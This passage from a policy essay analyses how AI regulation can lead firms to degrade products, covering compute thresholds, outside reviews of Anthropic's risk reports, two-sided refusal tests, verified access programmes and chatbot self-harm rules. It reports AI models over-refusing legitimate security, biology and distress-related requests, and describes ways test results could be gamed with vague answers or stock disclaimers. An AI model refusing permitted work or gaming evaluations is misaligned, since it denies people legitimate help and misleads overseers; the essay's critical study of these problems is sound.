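None of the three laws clearly requires an outsider to check the plan. The company writes it, runs the tests and judges the results. Miller and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet tested the penalties in practice.

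### Staying below a compute threshold

An employer could escape Local Law 144 by changing how much weight it gave a score. An AI developer may be able to escape these laws by changing how it trains a model, because coverage depends on the cost of training or the amount of computation (*compute*) used. If a duty starts at a certain amount of compute, a developer can comply by using slightly less. The resulting model might be less capable, which would be degradation, but it might also be less dangerous.

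A developer might be able to get around a compute threshold without giving up any capability. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites work by Hooker on how developers could avoid these thresholds with techniques such as federated learning, which spreads training across many separate computers. This is evidence that avoidance is possible, but not that any company has trained a model this way to escape a law.

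A model may fall just below the threshold without anyone intending it, because developers keep finding ways to produce the same ability with less compute. Its position alone would therefore not prove avoidance. Internal records from before training would be much better evidence. So would a cluster of models just under the threshold, if it appeared only after the law passed and only among the companies the law covers.

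Better methods are probably the more serious problem for a drafter, because they could eventually take dangerous models out of the law's scope even if every developer acts in good faith. California and New York can update their thresholds only by passing another statute, while the EU's law is more flexible.

### Promises a firm writes for itself

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a safety plan that it wrote itself. One advantage is that the developer knows its own models better than a legislature does and can update the plan as they change. Another is that the developer can't easily complain that the state imposed an unworkable rule.

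A developer chooses how precise the promises in its safety plan are. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge until outside experts have approved its safeguards. Another promises "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". If both release a model that scores 65% without consulting anyone, the first has broken its promise, while the second can argue that it kept its own. A careful lawyer would recommend the second wording, and more strongly if the penalties were higher.

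The American penalties are small for a company that can afford to train such models, so the fines alone may do little to discourage precision. Lawsuits may discourage it more. Miller and colleagues point out that risk assessments and incident reports could serve as evidence in negligence cases, and a precise promise that the company failed to keep would be especially useful to a plaintiff.

Some developers make precise promises anyway, perhaps because they want customers and employees to trust them. Anthropic's safety policy has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. The first is that the company sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is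 that AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly caused the increase.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the non-public version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

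Readers of the public report didn't learn about that possibility until METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the two versions. METR calculated from figures in the private version that a leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

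Anthropic's public sentence accurately reported its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's estimate for October shows how wide that uncertainty is. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A company that judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold of two has a lot of discretion when the evidence is this uncertain.

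The threshold did have some effect once outsiders could discuss it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may not have prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had already said it might meet the threshold soon. Still, outsiders could not have argued over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold if it had only promised to respond "appropriately" to faster research.

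Self-reporting also revealed a good deal without METR's help. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in one of its classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent writer welcomed how much alarming information the company published without having to, assuming it was not leaving out the worst.

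A reviewer can test that assumption only as far as their access allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments, as METR (2026) did in May when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. They are much less likely to find facts that the company left out.

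METR had far more evidence for the November assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could itself be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's because METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered.

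METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent, and the company could decline individual requests. A developer with more to hide could choose not to invite a reviewer at all. A statute could fix this by giving an official or an approved auditor the right to see the unredacted evidence in confidence.

### Banks and suspicious transactions

Firms can also make a reporting duty less useful by reporting too much. Most countries require banks to report transactions that look like money laundering, and fine those that don't. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how this system can fail. If the fines are too high, banks also report transactions that are only slightly suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to find the serious cases.

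Suppose, for example, that a bank sees three groups of unusual transactions: 100 with a 20% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.1% chance. A report costs the bank $50 to prepare, and it files one whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the expected fine for missing a real case exceeds $50. Investigators have time to check 100 reports and can't tell from the text which are the most suspicious, so they choose at random.

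| Expected fine per missed case | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Real cases investigators catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 40 | About 4 |
| $100,000 | 11,100 | 50 | Fewer than 1 |

Without a fine, the bank reports nothing. But with each increase beyond $1,000, the bank reports more real cases and investigators find fewer of them. A regulator who counted reports, or even the real cases among them, would conclude that the higher fines were working.

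The problem arises because reports cost the bank too little and look too similar. If the bank had to pay $450 to file each report, a $10,000 fine would again lead it to file only the 100 most suspicious ones. If it had to rank its reports honestly, investigators could start with those 100 no matter how high the fine was.

The evidence is better for the increase in reports than for the loss of information. American banks filed about 840,000 reports in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019. Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* puts American fines for money laundering and related offences at nearly $30 billion since 2008, and says the authorities receive too many useless reports. *Know your red flags* (2025), a working paper involving the Tax Justice Network, links a sharp rise in filings to growing awareness among banks and other firms, especially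 after record fines. Banks may also have filed more because they had become better at spotting crime. Takáts found the evidence available in 2006 consistent with his model, but this does not show that higher fines caused investigators to miss cases.

Others think the fines are too low. FDD (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank, describes a UBS company that failed to monitor more than 60,000 foreign currency transfers worth over $10 billion, despite a 2018 order to fix similar faults. It attributes this to penalties that often amount to a fraction of a bank's profits. Both complaints can be right. A bank has to look for suspicious transactions as well as report them, so a low fine may give it little reason to look, while a high one may lead it to report almost everything it sees.

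### Reporting AI incidents

The EU's definition of a serious AI incident could produce the same flood of reports. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" is especially hard to apply to a chatbot. When hundreds of millions of people use one, some will die by suicide, and some of those will have discussed their distress with it. The chatbot may have encouraged one person, delayed another's death and made no difference to a third. A developer can rarely tell from the chat log which of these happened. If it faces a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for missing a case, it may report every such death it learns of. Officials would then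 have to search many uninformative reports for the few that reveal a dangerous fault.

California's threshold of 50 deaths keeps the number of reports down but would exclude almost every case like that of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Such deaths might reveal a pattern long before 50 people died in a single incident. A better definition for chatbots might cover a single death or serious injury where the chat log contains specified conduct, such as the model giving instructions for suicide or discouraging the user from getting help. The developer could check for that conduct without deciding what caused the death or injury.

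Deadlines also affect how much firms report. A developer may not find out within New York's 72-hour limit whether its model contributed to a disaster, so the safe choice is to report first and investigate later. A short deadline makes sense, despite some false alarms, when the danger may be spreading, as it might after a model is stolen. It makes less sense for an isolated accident, where officials would learn more from a complete report two weeks later.

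A bank reports its customers' possible crimes, but an AI developer mostly reports its own possible failures, and a family's lawyer may later use the report in court. A developer may therefore over-report ambiguous incidents that make it look diligent and under-report the ones that make it look negligent. If a report could add $20 million to the damages in a lawsuit, for example, a $1 million penalty for staying silent would not be enough to make a company that cared only about money file it. Raising the penalty would produce more of the embarrassing reports, but also more of the useless ones. Protecting the report from use in lawsuits, while leaving the underlying chat logs available to the family, would encourage candour without increasing the number of useless reports.

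## Designs that make degradation costly

The drafter of a rule can change which response is cheapest for a firm by making it expensive to worsen a product or easier to improve one. Firms can game every design described here, and a design that works for homework questions may be dangerous for questions about viruses.

### Two-sided tests

A *two-sided test* fails a product that refuses too much as well as one that produces too much harmful output. China has an official one in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

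A model that answers everything fails the first set. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on that set but fails the second, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions, so widening a block is no longer a safe way to pass.

Luck affects the result because the questions are a sample. A model that wrongly refuses exactly 5% of such questions in the long run passes the second part about 57% of the time. A model with a true rate of 3% passes about 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% passes about 3% of the time. A developer who wants to be confident of passing therefore has to aim for a rate of roughly 3%, though being able to take the test repeatedly may make this unnecessary. A regulator should count every attempt, because a model with a true rate of 6% passes only about 28% of the time but has a better than 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts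 with fresh samples.

The percentages also apply only overall, so a model could fail every question on one subject and still pass. The bank of questions to refuse must contain at least 500 and cover 17 kinds of risk, with at least 20 on each. If only 20 of the 500 concern terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. A model could answer all 12, refuse the rest and still pass. It could also pass while refusing every harmless question about health. Separate limits for each subject would prevent this, but they would need larger samples.

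The standard does not specify who writes the questions. It applies to providers and describes the banks as part of preparing for an assessment, so providers probably write their own. Officials and outside assessors may use the same methods. A provider that writes both banks can fill them with easy cases and train the model on them. The standard calls for monthly updates, but these help only if someone else chooses the new questions. It would be better for an independent body to write the questions, keep them secret and include harmless requests from real users.

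Providers can also get around the limit by giving vague answers, because the test counts refusals. The standard tells providers to make answers more helpful, but assessors check this by looking for suitable measures in the provider's technical documents. This encourages providers to comply on paper without making their answers more helpful.

It is also uncertain how much force the thresholds have. They appear in an appendix marked "for reference", although the main text tells providers to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or designed to elicit illegal or unhealthy content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

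There is also no good evidence that the standard has changed how Chinese models behave. Six months after it took effect, Kimi K2.6 refused most of the harmless protein-design requests in RefusalBench. It could still pass the Chinese test, because the bank of questions that models are supposed to answer need not include protein design. DeepSeek's model refused fewer than 4% of the Wikipedia pages in Dai and colleagues' audit before the standard took effect, so a low refusal rate today may have nothing to do with the standard.

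The standard also enforces political censorship. Its first category of risk covers violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. But the questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse to discuss politics. Another test requires at least 90% of the model's output to be free of the listed risks. These rules push developers towards models that give approved answers, and users are less likely to notice a slanted answer than a refusal. Another country could copy the two-sided test without the politics, but whoever writes the two question banks will have a lot of influence over what people can learn from a chatbot.

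### Verified access for professionals

Verified access gives the developer evidence about who is asking, which the text of a request can't provide. The developer can then relax the filter for some people without relaxing it for everyone.

In the hypothetical service with a million requests, filter A's stricter setting wrongly blocked 59,988 harmless ones. Verified professionals might have sent 40,000 of those, along with two of the 196 harmful requests the filter caught. Exempting the professionals would then remove two-thirds of the wrong blocks and let two more harmful requests through, which is an excellent tradeoff for most dangers.

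Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, which the company describes on its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking weaknesses | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
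| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

The lowest level covers most of the defensive tasks that Campbell and colleagues found older models refusing. Two days is quick for planned work but too slow for someone who is first blocked while responding to an attack, so a security team would have to apply in advance. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who got approval from an earlier version of the programme within three hours of a block. This is a single case involving someone with a public record of security work, and others may wait much longer.

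OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier open to individual adults and a Red tier for approved organisations. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep the standard safeguards. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older, less capable model.

Applicants give up considerable privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the company's policy from July 2026 allows it to collect facial geometry. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks government ID and requires individuals to use a physical security key.

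Customers may also have to let the developer keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for that family of models so that the company can look for misuse. A hospital's security team might reasonably hesitate, since its requests could describe unfixed flaws in its own network. Anthropic lets some customers keep their existing exemptions and plans to let others store the data themselves.

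Biologists have waited longer than security teams for access. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government. It has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations, which must have controls against misuse by their own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

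These conditions make stolen or abused accounts less likely, but they favour established institutions. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. A new firm may be unable to get that job without the access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some individual users' access after an error in its verification process, and told them that reapplying would not guarantee they would get it back.

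A statute that requires an access programme for professionals should also set a deadline for decisions, require reasons for a rejection and make firms publish waiting times and approval rates. Otherwise, a firm could easily comply by offering a form that nobody reads. A firm could also cite the programme to justify blocking everyone else more broadly. Applicants would give up less privacy if professional bodies could issue a credential that every developer accepts, because a nurse or chemist could prove their profession once without sending a passport to each company.

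### Safe harbours for proportionate care

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. The mental health app discussed under bans and liability closes under this rule, because it earns $5 million but would spend $3 million on safety work and pay $4 million in damages, $1 million for each of the four remaining harms. If the safety work qualifies it for a safe harbour from those damages, it makes $2 million and stays open, and users keep an app worth $20 million a year to them.

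However, the four people who are still harmed get nothing. A legislature could instead make the protected firm pay a fixed $250,000 for each harm into a compensation fund, which would leave the firm with a profit of $1 million. The legislature could raise the payments until they total $2 million, the profit that keeps the app open.

A safe harbour can also keep a product open when its total costs exceed its value. If the app were worth only $6 million a year to users, that would be less than the $7 million in safety work and remaining harm. Its maker would still profit from keeping it open under a safe harbour, but would close it under strict liability. Safe harbours therefore suit products that are worth much more to users than they earn for the firm, as a chatbot's answers often are.

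The choice of which steps a safe harbour protects matters most. A safe harbour that rewarded refusals would encourage over-blocking, much as American copyright law encourages online services to remove too much. If a firm had to pass a two-sided test to qualify, it would lose the protection by refusing too often.

Once a firm has completed the list, it has little legal reason to do more, even if a cheap new safeguard becomes available. A drafter can limit this by updating the list on a fixed schedule and withdrawing protection from a firm that knew about a specific danger and ignored it.

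### Duties on both the developer and the deployer

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a duty on the deployer alone can reduce safety, since the developer may stop investing. Such a duty can also be hard to meet, because a company that builds a product on somebody else's model often can't change what the model refuses. Anthropic requires security firms to get separate approval for each client service that uses relaxed safeguards, and does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars customers from extending Daybreak to outside users, though it runs a separate partner programme for them.

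If a law made a security firm that uses another company's model responsible for over-refusal, the firm could do little except change supplier. It would be better to make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for the model's general behaviour and for offering deployers settings narrow enough to use. The deployer would be responsible for choosing the right settings, setting up a fallback and knowing who its users are, such as children or nurses.

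This costs more to enforce, because an inspector has to work out which firm caused a failure. The firms will also try to shift the risk by contract. For example, OpenAI's biology terms require most customers to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. That seems fair where the customer is at fault. But a statute should forbid a developer from using such clauses to pass on its own duty. Otherwise, small deployers with no bargaining power will have to accept that duty.

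### Rules with compliance built in

Giles (2022) argues in *Next Generation Compliance* that the design of a rule affects compliance far more than enforcement does. Legislators nonetheless usually respond to poor compliance by asking for tougher enforcement. Giles, who ran the enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2009 to 2017, reports that the rate of serious violations is 25% or more for most environmental rules.

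Giles's best evidence comes from two rules that applied to the same industry. Under New Source Review, an air pollution programme, over 70% of the largest companies with coal-fired power plants were in serious and continuing violation. Under the Acid Rain Program, compliance was over 99% with very little enforcement. Companies that complied with the second rule violated the first, so a general culture of compliance can't explain the difference.

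The Acid Rain Program capped the total sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power plants could emit, and companies needed one tradable allowance for each ton. Several details made cheating or neglect expensive:

- Monitors in the plants measured emissions continuously.
- When a monitor failed, the company had to assume emissions that were probably much higher than the real ones and buy allowances to match.
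- The EPA collected the data electronically and checked them automatically for gaps and inconsistencies.
- A company without enough allowances paid an automatic penalty set above the price of the missing ones.

The rule also benefited from luck, because rail deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper and so reduced the cost of complying. California had much more difficulty with a similar scheme called RECLAIM. The plants it covered were more varied, some monitoring equipment malfunctioned, and without automatic penalties the state had to audit each facility every year and pursue violators one by one. AI products differ from one another at least as much as RECLAIM's plants did.

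The Acid Rain Program avoided the central problem of compliance by degradation because it measured the pollution itself. A company could not comply by producing a label or a plan. An AI regulator usually can't measure harm that way, since a developer rarely learns what someone did with an answer. But a developer that runs its own model can record every request it blocks, so lost legitimate use is much easier to monitor continuously than misuse.

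The treatment of missing data would transfer well. Suppose a law limits wrongful refusals to an annual average of 3.5%, and a developer reports 3% for eleven months but has no records for the twelfth. If a missing month counts as 15%, the average comes to 4%, which is over the limit. The developer therefore has a strong reason to keep complete records, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone lost them deliberately.

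Another of Giles's cases concerns paraquat, a weedkiller so poisonous that a single sip can kill. Since 2000, 17 people, three of them children, had died after mistakenly drinking paraquat that someone else had poured into a drink container. Warnings had not solved the problem. In 2016 the EPA required packaging that releases the liquid only into proper spraying equipment. Farmers could still use paraquat, but pouring it into a drink container became nearly impossible.

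Some AI hazards allow a similar solution. A coding agent with access to a company's database might delete it by mistake. A rule could require the agent to work on a copy until a person approves the changes, which would prevent the loss without making the agent refuse any work. This approach doesn't help when the information itself is dangerous, because there is no way to provide the information while containing the danger.

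Giles chose four successes and four failures to illustrate an argument, so these cases can't show how often good design works. A law can also have high compliance without a good result; for example, almost every bakery could comply with the sesame law by adding sesame.

### Published refusal rates and a right of appeal

The EPA's greenhouse gas reporting rule requires about 8,000 facilities to report their emissions, and 98% comply. The rule does not limit emissions. Giles cites research suggesting that some reporting companies cut their emissions, though increases at facilities that don't have to report may have offset those cuts.

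Requiring developers to publish refusal rates could also discourage degradation, by letting customers and journalists compare them. Compliance would take little extra work, since developers already keep much of the data. But each firm would choose the measure that made it look best, such as the share of sessions with a refusal instead of the share of requests refused. A statute should specify the unit, count fallbacks separately from refusals, and require results for the professions most affected.

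A count of blocks also doesn't show how many were mistakes. Suppose a model blocks 2% of requests, and independent reviewers judge 700 of a random sample of 1,000 blocks harmless. Then about 1.4% of all requests are wrongly blocked. If reviewers also sample the requests the model answered to estimate how many dangerous ones got through, a regulator can tell whether the refusal rate is falling because the filter is better or because it is looser. The reviewers would have to read private conversations, so the rule should require names to be removed and let users opt out.

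Reviewers can also catch some vague answers by grading whether a sample of answers gave users what they asked for.

A right of appeal helps people whose cases don't show up in averages. In a September letter, Anthropic (2026) invited approved members of its cyber programme to report suspected false positives through a form and promised to review each block. OpenAI invites similar complaints from Daybreak users. Both companies do this voluntarily, and each judges complaints about its own blocks.

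An appeal is little help to someone with a single question about a medicine, who will have gone elsewhere by the time anyone replies. It is more useful for account bans, rejected applications for verified access and blocks that recur in someone's daily work. In these cases, a statute could require a reasoned answer within, say, ten working days and allow a further appeal to an independent reviewer. The reasons can't be too detailed, because an attacker could use them to find the classifier's limits. A firm could reject every appeal with the same paragraph, so the reviewer should publish how often it overturns each firm's decisions.

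### Signals that replace notices

People have to answer the same question in cookie banners on every site. A browser signal lets them answer it once, in their settings, and the browser then sends the answer to each site. Someone who meets 20 banners a day and spends five seconds on each loses about ten hours a year. A binding signal would save most of that time and stop websites from steering people with a highlighted "accept" button.

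A browser's privacy signal has to be binding. Do Not Track, an earlier signal, failed because websites could ignore it and most did. California now requires many businesses to treat a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. The EU's governments deleted browser signals from their version of the Digital Omnibus.

Publishers have a fair complaint that a single browser setting can't express that a reader trusts one newspaper and not another. They may also lose advertising income. A rule could let a site ask for an exception, but if it could ask on every visit, the requests would be much like the banners they replaced. Browser makers, some of which sell advertising, would also gain influence because many people never change a default.

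An age signal could serve a similar purpose for chatbots. A parent would set the child's age range on a phone, and each app would receive only "under 13" or "13 to 17". Operators could then apply the rules for minors without collecting a passport or selfie from every adult. Teenagers with an unsupervised device could get around the signal, so it would reduce the number of age checks but not eliminate them.

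### When a limit on refusals is dangerous

The main objection to two-sided tests is that developers may meet the limit on refusals by answering dangerous requests. A developer with a poor filter can either build a better one or loosen the one it has, and loosening it is much faster.

This objection is correct. If a law capped wrongful blocks at 1%, a developer with no better filter than filter A would go back from the strict setting to the original one. By the earlier figures, the filter would then block 49,990 fewer harmless requests but miss 16 more harmful ones.

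If each wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time, the cap is worthwhile as long as a miss does less than about $3,100 of harm on average. The harm from shoplifting tips and rude jokes is far below that. But suppose one in 10,000 missed requests about biological weapons leads to a disaster costing $10 billion. The average miss then costs $1 million, and the strict setting is clearly better. Nobody knows the real probability, but it would have to be more than 300 times lower for the cap to make sense.

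China's 95% threshold for questions a model should refuse has the same weakness. It allows the model to answer 15 out of 300 such questions. That is tolerable for insults, but one complete answer about a pathogen could be too many.

Biology is also where harmless and dangerous requests are hardest to separate. Anthropic notes that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A test that required models to answer professional toxicology questions would reward developers whose models answer the requests that attackers imitate.

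A limit on refusals suits everyday subjects, where examples of harmless questions are easy to collect and one mistake does limited damage. For a short list of catastrophic dangers, a statute should leave refusals uncapped and reduce the burden on users in other ways. It could require developers to fall back to a safer model, give verified professionals access, and justify any broad block again about every six months.

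Developers would then have a reason to describe as much as possible as catastrophic. A developer whose classifier blocks a pupil's question about cell division could claim the exemption for biological weapons. To limit this, a drafter could use the same dividing line as the August revision of Fable 5's biology filter and apply the cap to subjects such as schoolwork but not to virology or toxicology.

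### Matching the design to the obligation

The table pairs each common obligation with the cheap response a drafter should expect and the design most likely to discourage it.

| Obligation | Likely cheap response | Best counter-design |
|---|---|---|
| Warn or label | Add the notice and change nothing else | Tie the notice to a fault the firm can fix, and end the duty once it does |
| Ask for consent | Steer people towards accepting | A binding browser signal |
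| Ban a product or feature | Withdraw it, or switch it off for everyone | A route to approval for products that prove safe |
| Pay for harm | Refuse whole subjects or leave the market | A safe harbour for specified care, including a limit on over-refusal |
| Pass a test of harmful output, everyday subjects | Block more widely | A two-sided test with secret questions and a limit for each subject |
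| Pass a test of harmful output, catastrophic subjects | Block the whole field indefinitely | Fallback, verified access and regular review of the block, with no cap on refusals |
| Write a safety plan | Make vague promises | Measurable commitments, and outside access to the evidence |
| Report incidents | Report everything, or hide what looks negligent | A definition based on specified conduct, with limits on using reports in court |
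| Publish performance data | Choose a flattering measure or lose the records | A fixed measure, independent sampling and an unfavourable assumption for missing data |

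## A worked example: a rule on chatbots and self-harm

California already has a rule on what a companion chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide, and a drafter can apply the whole procedure to it, from wording to review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. These duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

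From July 1, 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". The legislature presumably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a cautious lawyer could read those words as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all. The ban on "suicide content" is ambiguous in the same way, since a caring reply to a suicidal person will often mention suicide.

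It is also unclear whom the rule covers. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the definition of a companion chatbot probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in *AB 1988*, reads SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot.

Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, keeps the protocol for users of all ages and adds a stricter one for children from July 1, 2027. If an operator decides that a child is in imminent danger, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that bars children avoids this duty and most others, but it has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

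### How many people the rule concerns

In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

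Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000. When something is this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. A hypothetical operator might receive 200 million messages a year, of which 100,000 express suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95,000 real cases and about 200,000 harmless messages. About two-thirds of the flagged messages would therefore be false alarms, perhaps written by novelists, nurses or students discussing *Romeo and Juliet*.

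How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the chatbot does next. Showing a student a hotline number before answering delays them by a few seconds, but if the chatbot ends the conversation, they don't get the help they came for.

### How chatbots respond now

Current models rarely say something harmful to a distressed user, but they are much worse at helping. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages. For each conversation, a clinician finalised a list of criteria for a good reply, and a panel of three AI judges checked the models' replies against it. The table shows the share of these criteria that models met, weighted by importance.

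| Part of the reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the user to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified. In most of these conversations the model still offered some way to reach a person, but in 5.5% it never did.

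Overall scores ranged from 41.2% for Llama 4 Maverick to 88.4% for Muse Spark 1.2. But a regulator should not use the overall score as its test. The score includes safety disclaimers, on which the median model got 8.3%, so a developer could raise its score by adding a standard sentence to every reply. Rein and colleagues also found that the rankings were sensitive to reply length, and they had only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply was adequate.

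Outright refusal is now mostly limited to particular models. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Depending on the source of the posts, Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused to engage with 21% to 28% of them, Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five hardly ever refused. But many replies that did engage had other faults, most often inattention to what the person had said. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, an AI judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model.

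Goel and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faulty replies. It set out three levels of concern and explained how to acknowledge the person's distress, check their immediate safety and direct them to support. A rule that only obliges firms to detect distress may therefore achieve little, because the model also needs instructions for responding to it. The protocol was part of the prompt, so a developer could add something similar without retraining its model.

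OpenAI reports a large improvement from its work with clinicians. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, but clinicians also judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o.

### Whether to keep talking

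According to Goel and colleagues, suicide-prevention guidance emphasises acknowledging a person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support. It also recommends safety planning, in which the person and a helper agree in advance what to do and whom to contact when suicidal thoughts return. A chatbot that gives a hotline number and then stops engaging follows only part of this guidance. But the guidance is for human helpers, and none of these tests followed real users to see whether a chatbot that kept talking helped them.

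A Californian bill, AB 1988, took the opposite approach. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the first message expressing an intent to harm oneself or others would trigger a warning and the number of the 988 crisis line. A second such message within 72 hours would suspend the conversation until an employee or agent of the operator had reviewed it. Supporters argue that a pause interrupts rumination, and that chatbots which agree with everything can reinforce a vulnerable person's beliefs. The Assembly passed the bill, but its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026).

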